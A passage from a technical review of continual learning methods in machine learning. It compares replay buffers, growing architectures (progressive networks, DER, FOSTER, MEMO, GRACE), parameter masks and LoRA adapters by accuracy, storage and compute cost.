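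Replaying a few exemplars many times doesn't always lead to harmful overfitting. Chaudhry and colleagues found that training repeatedly on even one example per class improved accuracy on old test images. They argue that the new tasks' data limit how closely the network can fit the exemplars. But their networks made only one pass through each task's data. They were also told the task at test time, so they didn't have to separate old classes from new ones. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) studied agents that learn by trial and error. Forgetting increased slightly when the buffer held only one in 200 past experiences, and the paper suggests overfitting as a possible cause.

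### Uneven forgetting

A network can forget some classes far more than others even when each has the same number of exemplars. Tamajo and colleagues measured this in 1,200 training stages sampled from experiments on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They varied the order of the classes, the number that arrived at each stage (10%, 20% or 50% of the total) and the share of each class's images kept as exemplars (8%, 20% or 40%). They defined forgetting as the drop in a class's accuracy divided by its accuracy when the network first learned it.

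Averaging forgetting over all classes hides large differences between them. On CIFAR-100, the gap between the most and least forgotten class was 0.59 on average after the second stage and 0.62 after the third. On Tiny ImageNet, it was 0.70 and 0.71. If two classes both start at 80% accuracy and have forgetting scores of 0.1 and 0.7, one falls to 72% and the other to 24%. The differences extend beyond a few extreme classes, since the more forgotten half averaged 0.25 to 0.28 above the other half.

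They then looked for measurements during training that would predict which classes the network forgets most. The best predictor compares the gradient from a class's exemplars with the gradient from all of its original images, using only the weights of the head. The more the difference between the two gradients works against the class, the more the network tends to forget it. This measurement's rank correlation with forgetting (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.86 to 0.88 on CIFAR-100 and 0.56 to 0.68 on Tiny ImageNet. The next best predictor was interference from the new classes' data, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.75 on CIFAR-100 and 0.46 to 0.53 on Tiny ImageNet.

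This suggests that some classes lose accuracy because a small sample represents them badly, though Tamajo and colleagues acknowledge that correlations don't prove the cause. The measurement also requires all the old images, so a learner that has only the buffer can't use it to decide which classes need help. Some of the unevenness may also come from similarity between classes. Even in joint training, adding oaks would probably reduce accuracy on maples but not on bicycles.

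One possible remedy is to change the weight of each new example. *Fair Class-Incremental Learning using Sample Weighting* (2024) chooses the weights so that the average update from the new data doesn't work against a disadvantaged group. This made accuracy more even between groups but somewhat lower overall.

### Condensed exemplars

A method can also create artificial images that represent a class more efficiently than selected real ones. *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation* (Nguyen, Dao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ProtoCore. It uses a pre-trained image decoder, which turns a list of numbers into a picture, and adjusts the numbers until the picture's features match the average features of the class. It also stores that average to keep the artificial images from drifting over many stages. During later training, it adds random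 noise to the features of the artificial images to give the head more varied examples of each old class.

The table compares final accuracy with that of iCaRL and of PBCS, a method that selects real exemplars by optimization.

| Method | Exemplars per class | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 50 tasks | ImageNet, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 20 real | 25.92% | 11.25% | 5.05% |
| PBCS | 20 real | 35.95% | 14.57% | 6.01% |
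| ProtoCore | 1 artificial | 18.26% | 12.31% | 6.57% |
| ProtoCore | 5 artificial | 31.17% | 15.29% | 9.03% |
| ProtoCore | 20 real, 1 artificial | 37.51% | 24.11% | 14.22% |

Five artificial images per class did better than iCaRL's 20 real ones in all three tests. One artificial image per class did worse than iCaRL with ten tasks but slightly better with 50 or 100. However, the iCaRL scores in this table are lower than the 42.9% that Prabhu and colleagues listed for iCaRL on CIFAR-100 with the same total number of exemplars, so the table's numbers are comparable only with each other.

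Nguyen and colleagues report that ProtoCore needs 0.26 MB of storage on CIFAR-100, compared with 6.2 MB for methods that keep 20 real images per class. But one uncompressed image per class already takes 0.31 MB, and five take 1.5 MB, so the 0.26 MB figure can't be paired with the accuracy of the five-image version. Creating the condensed images also adds to training time, which was 6.58 hours with ProtoCore, 0.93 with iCaRL and 9.79 with PBCS. On CIFAR-100, ProtoCore therefore saves at most about 6 MB compared with iCaRL but takes about seven times as long to train.

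## Networks that grow with each task and their costs

Replay limits forgetting by continuing to train on old tasks. Another approach is to freeze the weights that old tasks use and give each new task its own weights. Training a separate network for each task does this, but then no network can use what the others have learned. In *Progressive Neural Networks*, Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) connected the networks so that each new one could use the features of all the earlier ones.

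A progressive network starts as an ordinary network, called a column, which learns the first task. When the second task arrives, the first column's weights freeze for good and a new column with random weights joins it. Each layer of the new column receives the output of the layer below it and, through sideways connections, the output of the corresponding layer in the old column. With k columns, layer i of the newest one computes

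h(i, k) = f( W(i, k) · h(i−1, k) + Σ U(i, k, j) · h(i−1, j) ), summed over the earlier columns j < k

Here h(i, k) is the list of outputs of layer i in column k, W holds the column's own weights, U holds the sideways weights from column j, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. Training on task k changes only column k's W and U.

Forgetting is impossible because the connections run only from old columns to new ones. The first column's output depends only on the input and its own frozen weights, so later training can't change it. The second column's only other input comes from the first, so its output can't change either, and the same is true of every column before the newest.

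A network with ten columns produces ten outputs for every input. A column trained to distinguish cats from dogs will also produce an output for a picture of a cow. Rusu and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs the task identity at test time to select the right column.

### Counting the parameters

Suppose every layer has n units per column. W and each U then have n² weights, so column k has k blocks of n² weights per layer, one of its own and k − 1 from earlier columns. With K columns, the total per layer is 1 + 2 + … + K = K(K + 1)/2 blocks. Ten tasks need 55 blocks, compared with 10 for separate networks, and a hundred tasks need 5,050 instead of 100. The first layer is an exception because it reads the input directly and has no sideways connections. If n is 400, the 55 blocks have 8.8 million weights and take 35 MB at four bytes per weight.

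Rusu and colleagues describe a modification, called an adapter, to limit this growth. It joins the outputs of all earlier columns into one list, reduces this to n numbers with a matrix V, and passes them through a single matrix U to the new column. They state that the sideways connections then need about as many parameters as the first column, even when k is large.

The matrix sizes given for ordinary, fully connected layers contradict this. The joined list has (k − 1)n entries, so V has (k − 1)n² weights, as many as all the sideways matrices it replaces, and U adds another n². Ten columns therefore need 64 blocks per layer with adapters, nine more than without them. Adapters can save space in convolutional layers, where V is a 1 × 1 filter with a ninth of the weights of a 3 × 3 filter, but V still gets wider with every column. The paper's appendix correctly states that the number of parameters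 grows quadratically.

### What the sideways connections gain

Rusu and colleagues tested whether old columns help a new one learn, using agents that played altered versions of Pong, other Atari games and 3D mazes. They measured the area under the learning curve, as a percentage of the area for a single network trained only on the target game, so both faster learning and better final play raise the score. The table gives the mean and median over the games in each group.

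| Network | Pong variants | Atari | 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 181 / 160 | 133 / 110 | 235 / 112 |
| Two columns, the first random | 134 / 131 | 96 / 95 | 185 / 108 |
| Progressive, two columns | 209 / 169 | 132 / 112 | 491 / 115 |
| Progressive, three columns | 222 / 183 | 140 / 111 | – |
| Progressive, four columns | – | 141 / 116 | – |

Full finetuning trains one network on an earlier game and then continues training all its weights on the new one. Progressive networks clearly beat it on the Pong variants, but the two were nearly equal on Atari. In the mazes, progressive networks had a much higher mean (491 versus 235) but a similar median (115 versus 112), so a few mazes account for most of their advantage. The main benefit over finetuning is that a progressive network can still play the earlier games.

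The network with a random first column had nothing to transfer, yet it averaged 185 in the mazes. Some of the gain there must come from something other than earlier learning, such as the additional features. Reusing old features can also hurt performance. On Atari, networks that relied entirely on the old columns' visual features did worst, and networks that added new features to the old ones did best.

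Rusu and colleagues also measured how strongly the network's output responded to small changes in each feature. As the number of columns rose from two to four, the network used a smaller share of the old features, and the features in the newest column mattered less too. Much of the added capacity therefore went unused. They suggested pruning it or adding smaller columns.

### Low-rank sideways connections

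*LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (Kushawaha, Swikir and Abu-Dakka, 2026) makes the sideways connections smaller by replacing each d × d matrix with the product of a d × r matrix and an r × d matrix, which together have 2rd weights instead of d². The columns are 400 units wide, so a rank r of 8, for example, would reduce each connection from 160,000 weights to 6,400. The number of connections still grows quadratically, but at that rank the connections would need more space than the columns only after 51 tasks.

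Each connection also has a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its signal. Training can therefore turn off unhelpful connections from old columns.

On 12 simulated tasks for a robot arm, the new design succeeded in 97.8% of attempts on average, compared with 90.3% for separate networks and 77.4% for an ordinary progressive network. The ordinary progressive network failed completely on two tasks, assembly and placing an object on a shelf, but averaged 92.9% on the other ten, slightly above the 90.7% of separate networks. Its always-on, full-size connections therefore usually did no harm, but they may have prevented it from learning those two tasks at all. The new design changed both the rank and the gates, so these scores don't show which change solved the problem.

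The system gets the task identity from language. A frozen language model splits an instruction into steps and selects a column for each step from short written descriptions of what each column can do. If no column works, the system trains a new one. Kushawaha and colleagues tested it on a real robot arm, using 30 demonstrations per skill, with a six-step sequence that included emptying a glass, hanging up another and packing a box. It completed the sequence in four of five trials, with the steps always in the same order.

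### One head on many backbones

Progressive networks don't compare classes from different tasks, so they can't do class-incremental learning without help. Yan, Xie and He (2021), in *DER*, adapted the idea by joining the networks only at the end. DER stands for dynamically expandable representation, and it works as follows when new classes arrive:

1. Freeze the existing backbones and add a new one, starting from a copy of the most recent.
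2. Run each training image through all the backbones and join their features into one long list.
3. Feed this list to a single head with one output for every class so far, and train the head and the new backbone on the new images and the exemplars.
4. Reset the head and retrain it on a balanced selection of new images and exemplars.

During step 3, a temporary second head takes only the new backbone's features as input. It learns to tell the new classes from one another and from a single "other" class that contains all the old ones. This pushes the new backbone to learn features that separate old classes from new ones.

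Without sideways connections, the backbones' parameters grow in proportion to the number of tasks. The backbone that Yan and colleagues used has 11.2 million parameters, so ten stages require 112 million, which take up 448 MB, compared with 154 MB for the entire CIFAR-100 training set. After fifty stages, the backbones would take up 2.2 GB.

Yan and colleagues therefore pruned each new backbone by learning which of its channels could be removed. The table gives the number of parameters and the accuracy on CIFAR-100, both averaged over all stages. WA is the correction by Zhao and colleagues that rescales the head's weight vectors.

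| Method | Parameters, 10 stages | Accuracy, 10 stages | Parameters, 50 stages | Accuracy, 50 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA, one backbone | 11.2 million | 69.46% | 11.2 million | 64.32% |
| DER, unpruned | 61.6 million | 75.36% | 285.6 million | 72.41% |
| DER, pruned | 4.96 million | 74.64% | 10.15 million | 72.05% |

Pruned DER was more accurate than WA and used fewer parameters, so its advantage can't come from size alone. Freezing old features while learning new ones seems to matter more. However, pruning saves space only after a stage ends, because each stage still requires training a full-size backbone.

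DER also needs exemplars, and all the results in the table used 2,000 of them. Freezing the old backbones preserves the old features, but the head still has to tell old classes from new ones, so the new backbone must also learn features that separate them. Suppose each backbone in the four-image example can learn only one feature. The first backbone separates A from B by their first coordinate. A second backbone trained only on C and D would learn the first coordinate again, so the joined features would be (−1, −1) for both A and C, and no head could tell them apart. With A and B in the buffer, the second backbone can learn the second coordinate, which separates the old images from the new ones.

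Yan and colleagues measured how much added backbones help when exemplars are available. After ten stages, final accuracy was 40.81% without the added backbones, 63.07% with them, and 65.34% with both the backbones and the temporary head. They also retrained the final head on all the old data instead of just the exemplars. Average accuracy across stages rose only from 74.64% to 76.14%, so 2,000 exemplars were nearly enough to train the head. This comparison doesn't show how much the backbones would have improved with more old images.

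### Compressing two backbones into one

A network may need the additional backbone only while it is learning. *FOSTER* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) adds one backbone at each stage and then compresses the result into a single network. The first step is based on gradient boosting, in which each new model learns to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The old network stays frozen, and the new backbone adds corrections to the old network's scores for old classes and supplies all the scores for new classes.

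In the second step, a new single-backbone network learns to imitate the combined model's outputs on the new images and exemplars. Classes with few images get more weight. The compressed network then serves as the old network at the next stage. Storage between stages never exceeds one backbone, but compression requires three in memory, two for the combined model and one for the new network.

On CIFAR-100 in ten stages, FOSTER averaged 72.90%, while Wang and colleagues list 69.74% for DER. The real difference is probably smaller, because Yan and colleagues had reported 71.29% for unpruned DER with the same type of small backbone. FOSTER also trained with AutoAugment, a strong set of image distortions, which may explain part of its lead. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, FOSTER averaged 68.34% with one compressed backbone, roughly matching the 68.84% that unpruned DER reached with ten full ones.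 The 66.73% listed for DER comes from its pruned version.

FOSTER still needs exemplars. In a test that started with 50 classes and added the rest in five stages, its final accuracy was 53.53% with five exemplars per class and 71.4% with 200 per class (40% of the training images).

### Many tasks in one network

A large network usually has more weights than one task needs, so several tasks can share it without overwriting one another's weights. *PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) trains a network on a task, sets the smallest 50% or 75% of its weights to zero, and briefly retrains the rest to recover the lost accuracy. It then freezes the retrained weights and trains the zeroed ones on the next task. The network also uses the frozen weights for that task, but training no longer changes them.

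PackNet has to record only which task first used each weight, since every later task uses it too. This takes at most log₂(K) bits per weight for K tasks, rounded up to a whole number. On a 537 MB image network, the record takes about 17 MB for two tasks and 34 MB for four. A single PackNet network that classified ImageNet photographs, birds, cars and flowers took 595 MB including heads, while four separate networks took 2,173 MB. The single network's error rates were 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points higher than those of the separate networks.

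The free weights eventually run out. If PackNet frees 75% of each task's weights, 75% of the network is available for the second task, 56% for the third and less than 6% for the eleventh. In the experiments by Kushawaha and colleagues, PackNet averaged 23.2% on the 12 robot tasks and scored zero on the last seven, as expected if it had run out of free weights.

HAT, the method behind several of the detectors described earlier, assigns units instead of individual weights to tasks. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018) multiply each unit's output by a learned value between 0 and 1, with a separate value for each task. Training pushes these values toward 0 or 1. If a and b are the highest values that the two units joined by a weight have had in earlier tasks, HAT multiplies the weight's gradient by 1 − min(a, b). The weight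 is frozen if both a and b are 1 and free to change if either is 0. A penalty discourages the use of new units for each task but doesn't apply to units that earlier tasks already use.

Masking hidden units takes far less storage than masking weights. For the Split MNIST network, a mask with one bit per hidden unit takes 100 bytes per task, and a mask with one bit per weight takes about 60,000 bytes.

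Serrà and colleagues compared HAT with other methods on eight image datasets in random order, giving every method 7.1 million parameters. On their scale, 0 means the same accuracy as joint training and −1 means random guessing. After all eight tasks, HAT scored −0.06, the progressive network −0.11 and EWC −0.25. The progressive network can't forget, so it must have scored below joint training because it learned the tasks less well. Fitting eight columns and their connections into 7.1 million parameters makes each column narrow, whereas HAT can give a hard task more units than an easy one.

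*Supermasks in Superposition* leaves all the weights at their random starting values. As Kim and colleagues describe it, training gives every weight a score for each task and keeps only the weights with the highest scores. The system stores only the masks, because it can regenerate the weights from the random seed.

The paper divided ImageNet into 100 tasks of ten classes and gave the system the task identity. The masks for all 100 tasks took 65 to 195 MB, depending on how many weights they kept, and accuracy ranged from 86.37% to 89.58%. A hundred separate networks reached 92.55% but took 10,223 MB. One ordinary network of the same design takes 102 MB, more than the smallest set of masks.

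*ImpressLearn* (2022) argues that independent masks transfer nothing between tasks and use a lot of memory for each new task. The first criticism is too strong, since SupSup can start a new mask from the average of the old ones, which improved its accuracy. Whether the second holds depends on the comparison, because a mask takes 0.65 to 1.95 MB per ImageNet task, which is small next to a network but much larger than HAT's list of units.

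### Small adapters for pre-trained models

For large pre-trained models, researchers often give each task a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a product BA of two thin matrices added to a frozen weight matrix W. If W is m × n and the rank is r, the adapter has r(m + n) parameters.

*Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) compares two ways to keep adapters from accumulating. One trains a single adapter on all tasks in turn, and the other adds each finished adapter to W and starts a new one. Both keep the size fixed but change weights that old tasks use. Separate frozen adapters leave old tasks' weights unchanged, but the network grows with each task.

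In *Latent-LoRA*, Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues (2026) made each adapter smaller. They found the main directions of each pre-trained weight matrix, froze them, and trained only an r × r matrix that mixes them. This reduced the adapter for T5-Large, a language model, from 2.36 million parameters per task to 147,000, and the adapter for the larger Llama-2-13B from 6.55 million to 82,000.

A model with frozen adapters can still perform poorly if it uses the wrong ones. On a sequence of 15 language tasks without task identities, O-LoRA, which adds up all its adapters for every input, averaged 27.91% and lost 17.23 points to forgetting. Latent-LoRA, which weights each adapter by the estimated probability of its task, averaged 48.60% and lost only 0.01 points.

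To estimate these probabilities, Latent-LoRA stores a few average input vectors per task and one shared matrix that records how the entries of input vectors vary together. Rahimi Azghan and colleagues call the storage per task negligible. The matrix doesn't grow with more tasks, but it is larger than the adapters. For Llama-2-13B, whose input vectors have 5,120 entries, the matrix has about 26 million entries, while 15 adapters have 1.2 million parameters in total. The matrix is still tiny compared with the model's 13 billion parameters.

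*The Geometry Is the Memory* (2026) applies a similar approach to class-incremental learning, using stored class averages and a shared matrix of this kind to select adapters. It reports that selecting the right task's adapter more often didn't always improve classification, because the way the selected adapters are combined also matters.

Other recent methods share parts between adapters. *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (2026) keeps one evolving set of directions for all tasks and stores only each task's coefficients. A single network can also generate an adapter from a description of the task. *Nonlinearity as Rank* (2026) compared such a generator, which has 54.33 million parameters, with its own compact adapters, which average 0.222 million parameters each. Storing the adapters separately takes less space until there are about 245 tasks, but the generator needs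 no training data for a new task.

The next table shows how much space one layer of 400 × 400 weights would take after ten tasks, assuming four bytes per number, one bit per entry in a weight mask, and rank 8 for low-rank parts.

| Method | What it stores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive network, no adapters | 10 matrices and 45 full connections | 35.2 MB |
| Low-rank progressive network | 10 matrices and 45 thin connections | 7.6 MB |
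| Separate networks | 10 matrices | 6.4 MB |
| LoRA | 1 matrix and 10 adapters | 0.90 MB |
| PackNet | 1 matrix and 4 bits per weight | 0.72 MB |
| Latent-LoRA | 1 matrix, its main directions and 10 tiny adapters | 0.67 MB |
| HAT | 1 matrix and 10 lists of 400 values | 0.66 MB |
| SupSup | 10 masks | 0.20 MB |

The methods near the bottom add little storage because all ten tasks share one matrix. Sharing works only if the matrix has enough spare capacity or, for the adapters, if pre-training has already provided most of what the tasks need.

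### The cost of each prediction

Growing networks can also be slower to run. Running column k of a progressive network requires running all the earlier columns too, for a total of k(k + 1)/2 blocks per layer. The first task needs one block and the tenth needs 55. If ten tasks are equally common, the average is 22 blocks per layer, compared with one for separate networks.

DER runs every backbone on every image, which Hemati and colleagues list among its drawbacks. Without pruning, each prediction after ten stages takes about ten times as much computation as with one backbone. Yan and colleagues measured 1.07 milliseconds per ImageNet image for DER, slightly more than the 0.99 for methods with one backbone, but DER's time is presumably for the pruned version.

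Masks add almost no computation when the task is known. In SupSup, applying one takes about 1% of the time needed to run the network. When the task isn't known, masks still save storage but can require more computing time. Mallya and Lazebnik point out that PackNet can't produce outputs for all tasks in one run, because each mask changes the features throughout the network. A system that tries every mask on every image has to run the network ten times for ten tasks, as many runs as ten separate networks would need, unless it can first infer the task with less computation.

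Prediction time doesn't always grow in proportion to the number of operations. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a small module for each task, and each module can combine the outputs of earlier ones. In theory, the number of operations per prediction grows with the square of the number of tasks, but the measured time didn't grow that fast in tests with up to 300 tasks.

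## Exemplars and added networks compared under one budget

Stored images and stored networks both take up memory, so two methods are hard to compare fairly unless they use the same total amount. DER kept the same 2,000 exemplars as the replay methods it was compared with, but it also kept a backbone for every stage. In *A Model or 603 Exemplars*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022) put both kinds of memory on one scale by calculating how many images would fit in the memory each backbone uses.

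### The price of a network in images

ResNet32, the usual backbone for CIFAR-100, has 463,504 parameters and takes 1.85 MB at four bytes per parameter. That is the size of 603 uncompressed CIFAR images at 3,072 bytes each. ResNet18, the usual backbone for ImageNet, has 11.2 million parameters and takes 44.7 MB, the size of 297 ImageNet images at 150,528 bytes each.

For CIFAR-100 in ten stages, the memory at the end is as follows.

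| What the method stores | Replay | DER |
|---|---|---|
| Backbones | 1.9 MB (one) | 18.5 MB (ten) |
| 2,000 exemplars | 6.1 MB | 6.1 MB |
| Total | 8.0 MB | 24.7 MB |

The 16.7 MB difference is enough to store 5,431 more images. A replay method with DER's memory budget can therefore keep 7,431 exemplars, or 74 per class instead of 20. When Zhou and colleagues gave iCaRL these extra exemplars, its average accuracy across stages rose from 62% to 70%, compared with 71.5% for DER. DER's lead in earlier comparisons, often ten points or more, had come mostly from its additional memory.

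DER does worse than replay methods when the memory budget is smaller. To fit ten backbones and its exemplars into 8.0 MB, it has to use tiny networks with two convolutional layers, which learn even the first classes poorly. At 13.0 MB, it can fit ten 14-layer networks, and it outperforms replay methods that use the same memory for 3,634 exemplars. Saving networks is therefore better than saving more exemplars only when the budget is large enough for each network to be reasonably good.

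Image size matters as much as budget size. On CIFAR-100, nine extra backbones take as much memory as 11% of the training set. On the full ImageNet, they take as much as 2,672 photographs, 0.2% of the training set and fewer than three more per class. Replay gains little from so few images. With equal memory on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, DER finished at 58.3% accuracy and WA, the best replay method in the comparison, at 43.2%.

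The number of exemplars that fit in the memory of one network also depends on the backbone. Yan and colleagues had used a ResNet18 for CIFAR-100, and one ResNet18 takes as much memory as 14,553 CIFAR images. Four of them take more memory than the entire training set, so a replay method with the same budget could store every training image.

Several choices in this accounting affect the result. Compressing the images would shrink the exemplars, and storing weights at two bytes each would halve the size of a network. Zhou and colleagues also left out DER's pruning step, whose code was not public, because they found that it saved few parameters and lowered accuracy. Yan and colleagues, though, had reported that pruning shrank DER by more than 90%, which would leave room for many more exemplars. The budgets also match only at the end. After the second stage, DER has two backbones and uses 9.9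 MB, while a replay method may already be using all 24.7 MB. This favors replay in accuracy averaged over the stages, so final accuracy is the fairer measure.

A replay method can also use spare memory for one larger network. Zhou and colleagues tried this with backbones of up to 110 layers. With a budget of 24.7 MB, more exemplars eventually stopped helping much, and a larger backbone was a better use of the memory. With 13.0 MB, they found no consistent rule.

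### MEMO shares the early layers

Zhou and colleagues compared the ten complete backbones that DER trains on CIFAR-100 and found that their early layers produced very similar features, while their late layers differed. When they trained a single network on one task after another, the early layers also changed much less than the late ones. Early layers tend to detect general patterns that are useful for any picture, so a new copy for each task adds little.

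MEMO keeps one set of early layers and adds a new copy of only the last group of layers for each task. A single head takes the outputs of all the copies as input, as in DER. On CIFAR-100 in ten stages, MEMO needs 3.62 million parameters, compared with 4.63 million for DER. The saving is only 22% because the last group contains most of a ResNet32's weights, but it frees enough memory for 1,312 more exemplars. Copying the last two groups instead of one gave slightly higher accuracy when the number of exemplars was the same, but lower accuracy when total memory was the same.

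MEMO always freezes the old copies of the late layers. Whether to freeze the shared early layers depends on how many classes the first task has. On CIFAR-100, freezing them helped when the first task had more than about 20 classes, since the network had trained on enough variety to learn general features. With fewer classes, it was better to keep training them. But this changes the input to the old copies, so their outputs can drift even though their own weights are frozen. MEMO relies on exemplars to limit the damage, whereas DER avoids this drift because its old backbones are frozen entirely.

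### GRACE adds a backbone only when the old one is full

DER adds a backbone at every stage, and FOSTER always compresses back to one. Garcia-Castañeda, Irureta and colleagues (2026), in *Grow, Assess, Compress*, proposed a method, GRACE, that decides at each stage which of the two to do:

1. Grow: freeze the existing backbones and train a new one on the new classes and the exemplars, as in DER.
2. Assess: measure the effective rank of the features from the most recent of the old backbones, which indicates how many independent directions those features use.
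3. If the rank is above a threshold, treat the old backbone as full, freeze it for good and keep the new one.
4. If the rank is below the threshold, compress the two into one by training a "student" backbone to imitate both.

Each compression loses a little of what the network has learned, so GRACE lowers the threshold after each one and resets it when it keeps a new backbone.

The student starts from a weighted average of the two backbones' weights. The old backbone's weight in this average depends on two ratios. If it has learned 30 classes and ten more arrive, the old classes make up 30/40 of the total, or 0.75. Each new class has 500 images and each old class has about 67 exemplars, so the new classes' share is 500/567, or 0.88. The old backbone's weight lies between these two numbers. This protects the old backbone by giving it more weight when it has many classes to preserve or when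 new classes have many more images than old ones. In ten stages on CIFAR-100, GRACE finished at 60.80%, compared with 47.64% without this starting point. A plain average of the two backbones reached 60.02%, so most of the gain came from including the old weights in the starting point rather than from how they were mixed.

GRACE ended those ten stages with five backbones and about the same accuracy as DER, which had ten. Over 26 stages, GRACE kept seven backbones while DER kept 26, and its final accuracy was less than a point lower. Garcia-Castañeda and colleagues then gave every method the same memory as DER by adding exemplars. The table shows final accuracy.

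| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 stages | CIFAR-100, 20 stages | ImageNet-100, 10 stages | ImageNet-100, 20 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 56.37% | 60.83% | 53.58% | 54.96% |
| iCaRL | 59.08% | 61.40% | 59.42% | 59.86% |
| FOSTER | 60.26% | 63.28% | 61.16% | 59.82% |
| DER | 60.47% | 56.89% | 67.00% | 64.62% |
| MEMO | 61.57% | 62.14% | 65.14% | 60.60% |
| GRACE | 65.28% | 65.17% | 69.22% | 68.84% |

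On CIFAR-100, plain replay did better with 20 stages than with ten, although longer sequences are normally harder. This is because DER's 20 backbones raise the memory budget for every method, which lets replay keep 13,466 exemplars, more than a quarter of the training set. DER gained little from its extra backbones and finished about four points below plain replay. On ImageNet-100, where the memory for one backbone holds a much smaller share of the training set, DER stayed well ahead of replay.

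GRACE, which both stores exemplars and adds networks, did best in all four tests. In the ten-stage CIFAR-100 test, it had five backbones and 5,017 exemplars, and the additional exemplars raised its final accuracy by 4.5 points. It saves memory but needs more computation, because it trains a new backbone at every stage and a student network at every compression.

### Storage prices and computing prices

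These comparisons treat memory as the scarce resource, as most of the field does. In *Continual Learning*, Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023) examined 77 papers from four major conferences in 2022 and 2023. All but three limited the number of stored examples, and most of the papers stored none or only a small fraction. More than half never mentioned how much computation their methods required.

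In a data center, however, storage costs far less than computation. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, put Google's prices at about 2 cents a month to store a gigabyte and $3 an hour to rent one A100, a graphics processor used for training. At that storage price, the 16.7 MB difference between replay and DER on CIFAR-100 costs 0.03 cents a month. Storing 33 GB of ImageNet data cost 66 cents a month, while one training run of a million steps cost about $500, enough to store the data for 63 years.

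Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Forgetting*, give similar figures for Amazon in 2024. Storing a terabyte for a month cost less than $25, and an hour on a machine with eight A100s cost more than $30.

### Learning with a limit on computation

Prabhu and colleagues therefore reversed the usual limits, letting the learner keep every image it has seen but allowing it only a fixed number of training steps each time new data arrive. In one test, a network that already knew ImageNet's 1,000 classes learned 1,000 more over 20 stages, with 60,000 new images per stage. At each stage, it could take 400 steps of 1,500 images, or 600,000 images in total. By the last stage, it had stored 2.4 million images and could train on only a quarter of them. Another test used a stream of 580,000 landmark photographs in the order people had uploaded them.

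The baseline drew random images from everything stored, with equal numbers from each class, and trained on them in the ordinary way. None of the more elaborate methods consistently beat it. Choosing informative images takes computing time, so the methods that did this could run only half as many training steps and were less accurate. Training only on the newest data took little computation but made the network forget the original classes. BiC's correction of the head came close to the baseline, while WA's did much worse. Both correct for the imbalance between old and new classes that small buffers cause, but this imbalance largely disappears when the learner stores everything and samples the classes equally.

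Methods that imitate the old network's outputs have to run that network on every image, so Prabhu and colleagues allowed them two-thirds as many steps as the baseline. The best of these methods averaged 64.0% on the new ImageNet classes, compared with 64.9% for the baseline, and 26.4% on the landmarks, compared with 35.7%. The step limit was slightly too strict. Prabhu and colleagues assume that a forward pass takes half as much computation as a backward pass, so the extra forward pass adds a third to the computation per step, and three-quarters as many steps would have matched the baseline's total. The additional steps might have closed the one-point gap on ImageNet but probably not the nine-point gap on the landmarks.

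Imitation became more competitive as the compute budget grew. On the landmarks, its final accuracy was 11.4 points below the baseline's with 40 steps per stage and 3.9 points below with 400. Earlier studies that favored imitation had usually set no limit on how long each method trained.

Training only the head also saves computation, but how well it works depends on the backbone. Prabhu and colleagues allowed head-only training three times as many steps because each step takes less computation. With a backbone pre-trained on ImageNet, it finished 23.7 points below full training on the landmarks. With one that had also been pre-trained on a billion Instagram pictures, the gap was 9.5 points. Training only the head on the stronger backbone beat full training of the weaker one by 8.1 points on average. Good pre-training can therefore replace much of the computation a continual learner would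 otherwise need.

### What happens as the buffer grows

Cho and colleagues measured how much the elaborate methods still help when exemplars are plentiful. They trained on CIFAR-100 in ten stages and varied the buffer from 20 images per class to all 500. The table shows average accuracy, with their own method, Weight Space Consolidation, in the last column.

| Exemplars per class | Plain replay | WA | DER | FOSTER | Weight Space Consolidation |
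|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (4%) | 48.63% | 61.32% | 63.95% | 66.22% | 52.16% |
| 80 (16%) | 63.78% | 66.19% | 70.13% | 67.67% | 66.89% |
| 200 (40%) | 71.60% | 71.42% | 74.64% | 73.53% | 74.49% |
| 400 (80%) | 75.71% | 73.83% | 75.60% | 77.28% | 77.71% |
| 500 (100%) | 77.02% | 74.09% | 75.92% | 78.07% | 78.16% |

DER led plain replay by 15 points with the smallest buffer and by 3 points with 200 exemplars per class, but had no lead with 400. On ImageNet-100, DER led by 21 points with 20 exemplars per class, and replay was slightly ahead with 600, which is nearly half the data.

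The table also allows a rough check of the equal-memory comparison. DER with 20 exemplars per class used 24.7 MB and reached 63.95%, while plain replay with 80 per class used 26.4 MB and reached 63.78%.

FOSTER remained accurate with large buffers, but it took four to five times as long to train as replay. Weight Space Consolidation took about as long as replay.

A larger buffer lengthens training for every method. If each stage trains on the stored exemplars as well as its new data, ten stages take 10 + 45s times the work of training on one stage's new data, where s is the share of old data kept. The multiple is 11.8 when 4% of old data is kept, 28 at 40% and 55 at 100%. Reaching the 77.02% in the bottom row therefore takes as much computation as full retraining at every stage, unless the network needs fewer passes through the data. Buffers are most useful at intermediate sizes, which prevent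 most forgetting but still leave much of the old data out of each training run.

The number of stages the classes are divided into also matters less when the buffer is large. When Cho and colleagues used 20 stages instead of ten, plain replay lost 3.9 points with 20 exemplars per class but only 0.7 with 200.

### Large buffers and the loss of plasticity

As the buffer grew, the networks forgot less but did worse on the newest classes. Cho and colleagues interpret this as a loss of plasticity. At the tenth stage, new images make up 74% of the training data when 20 exemplars are stored per class, and 10% when all 500 are stored. The network already fits most of the old images, so they produce small gradients and shrink the average update.

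Lower accuracy on new classes is weak evidence for this explanation. A small buffer biases a network toward predicting new classes, which raises its accuracy on images from those classes. A larger buffer removes this bias, so accuracy on new classes could fall even if the network learned them as easily as before.

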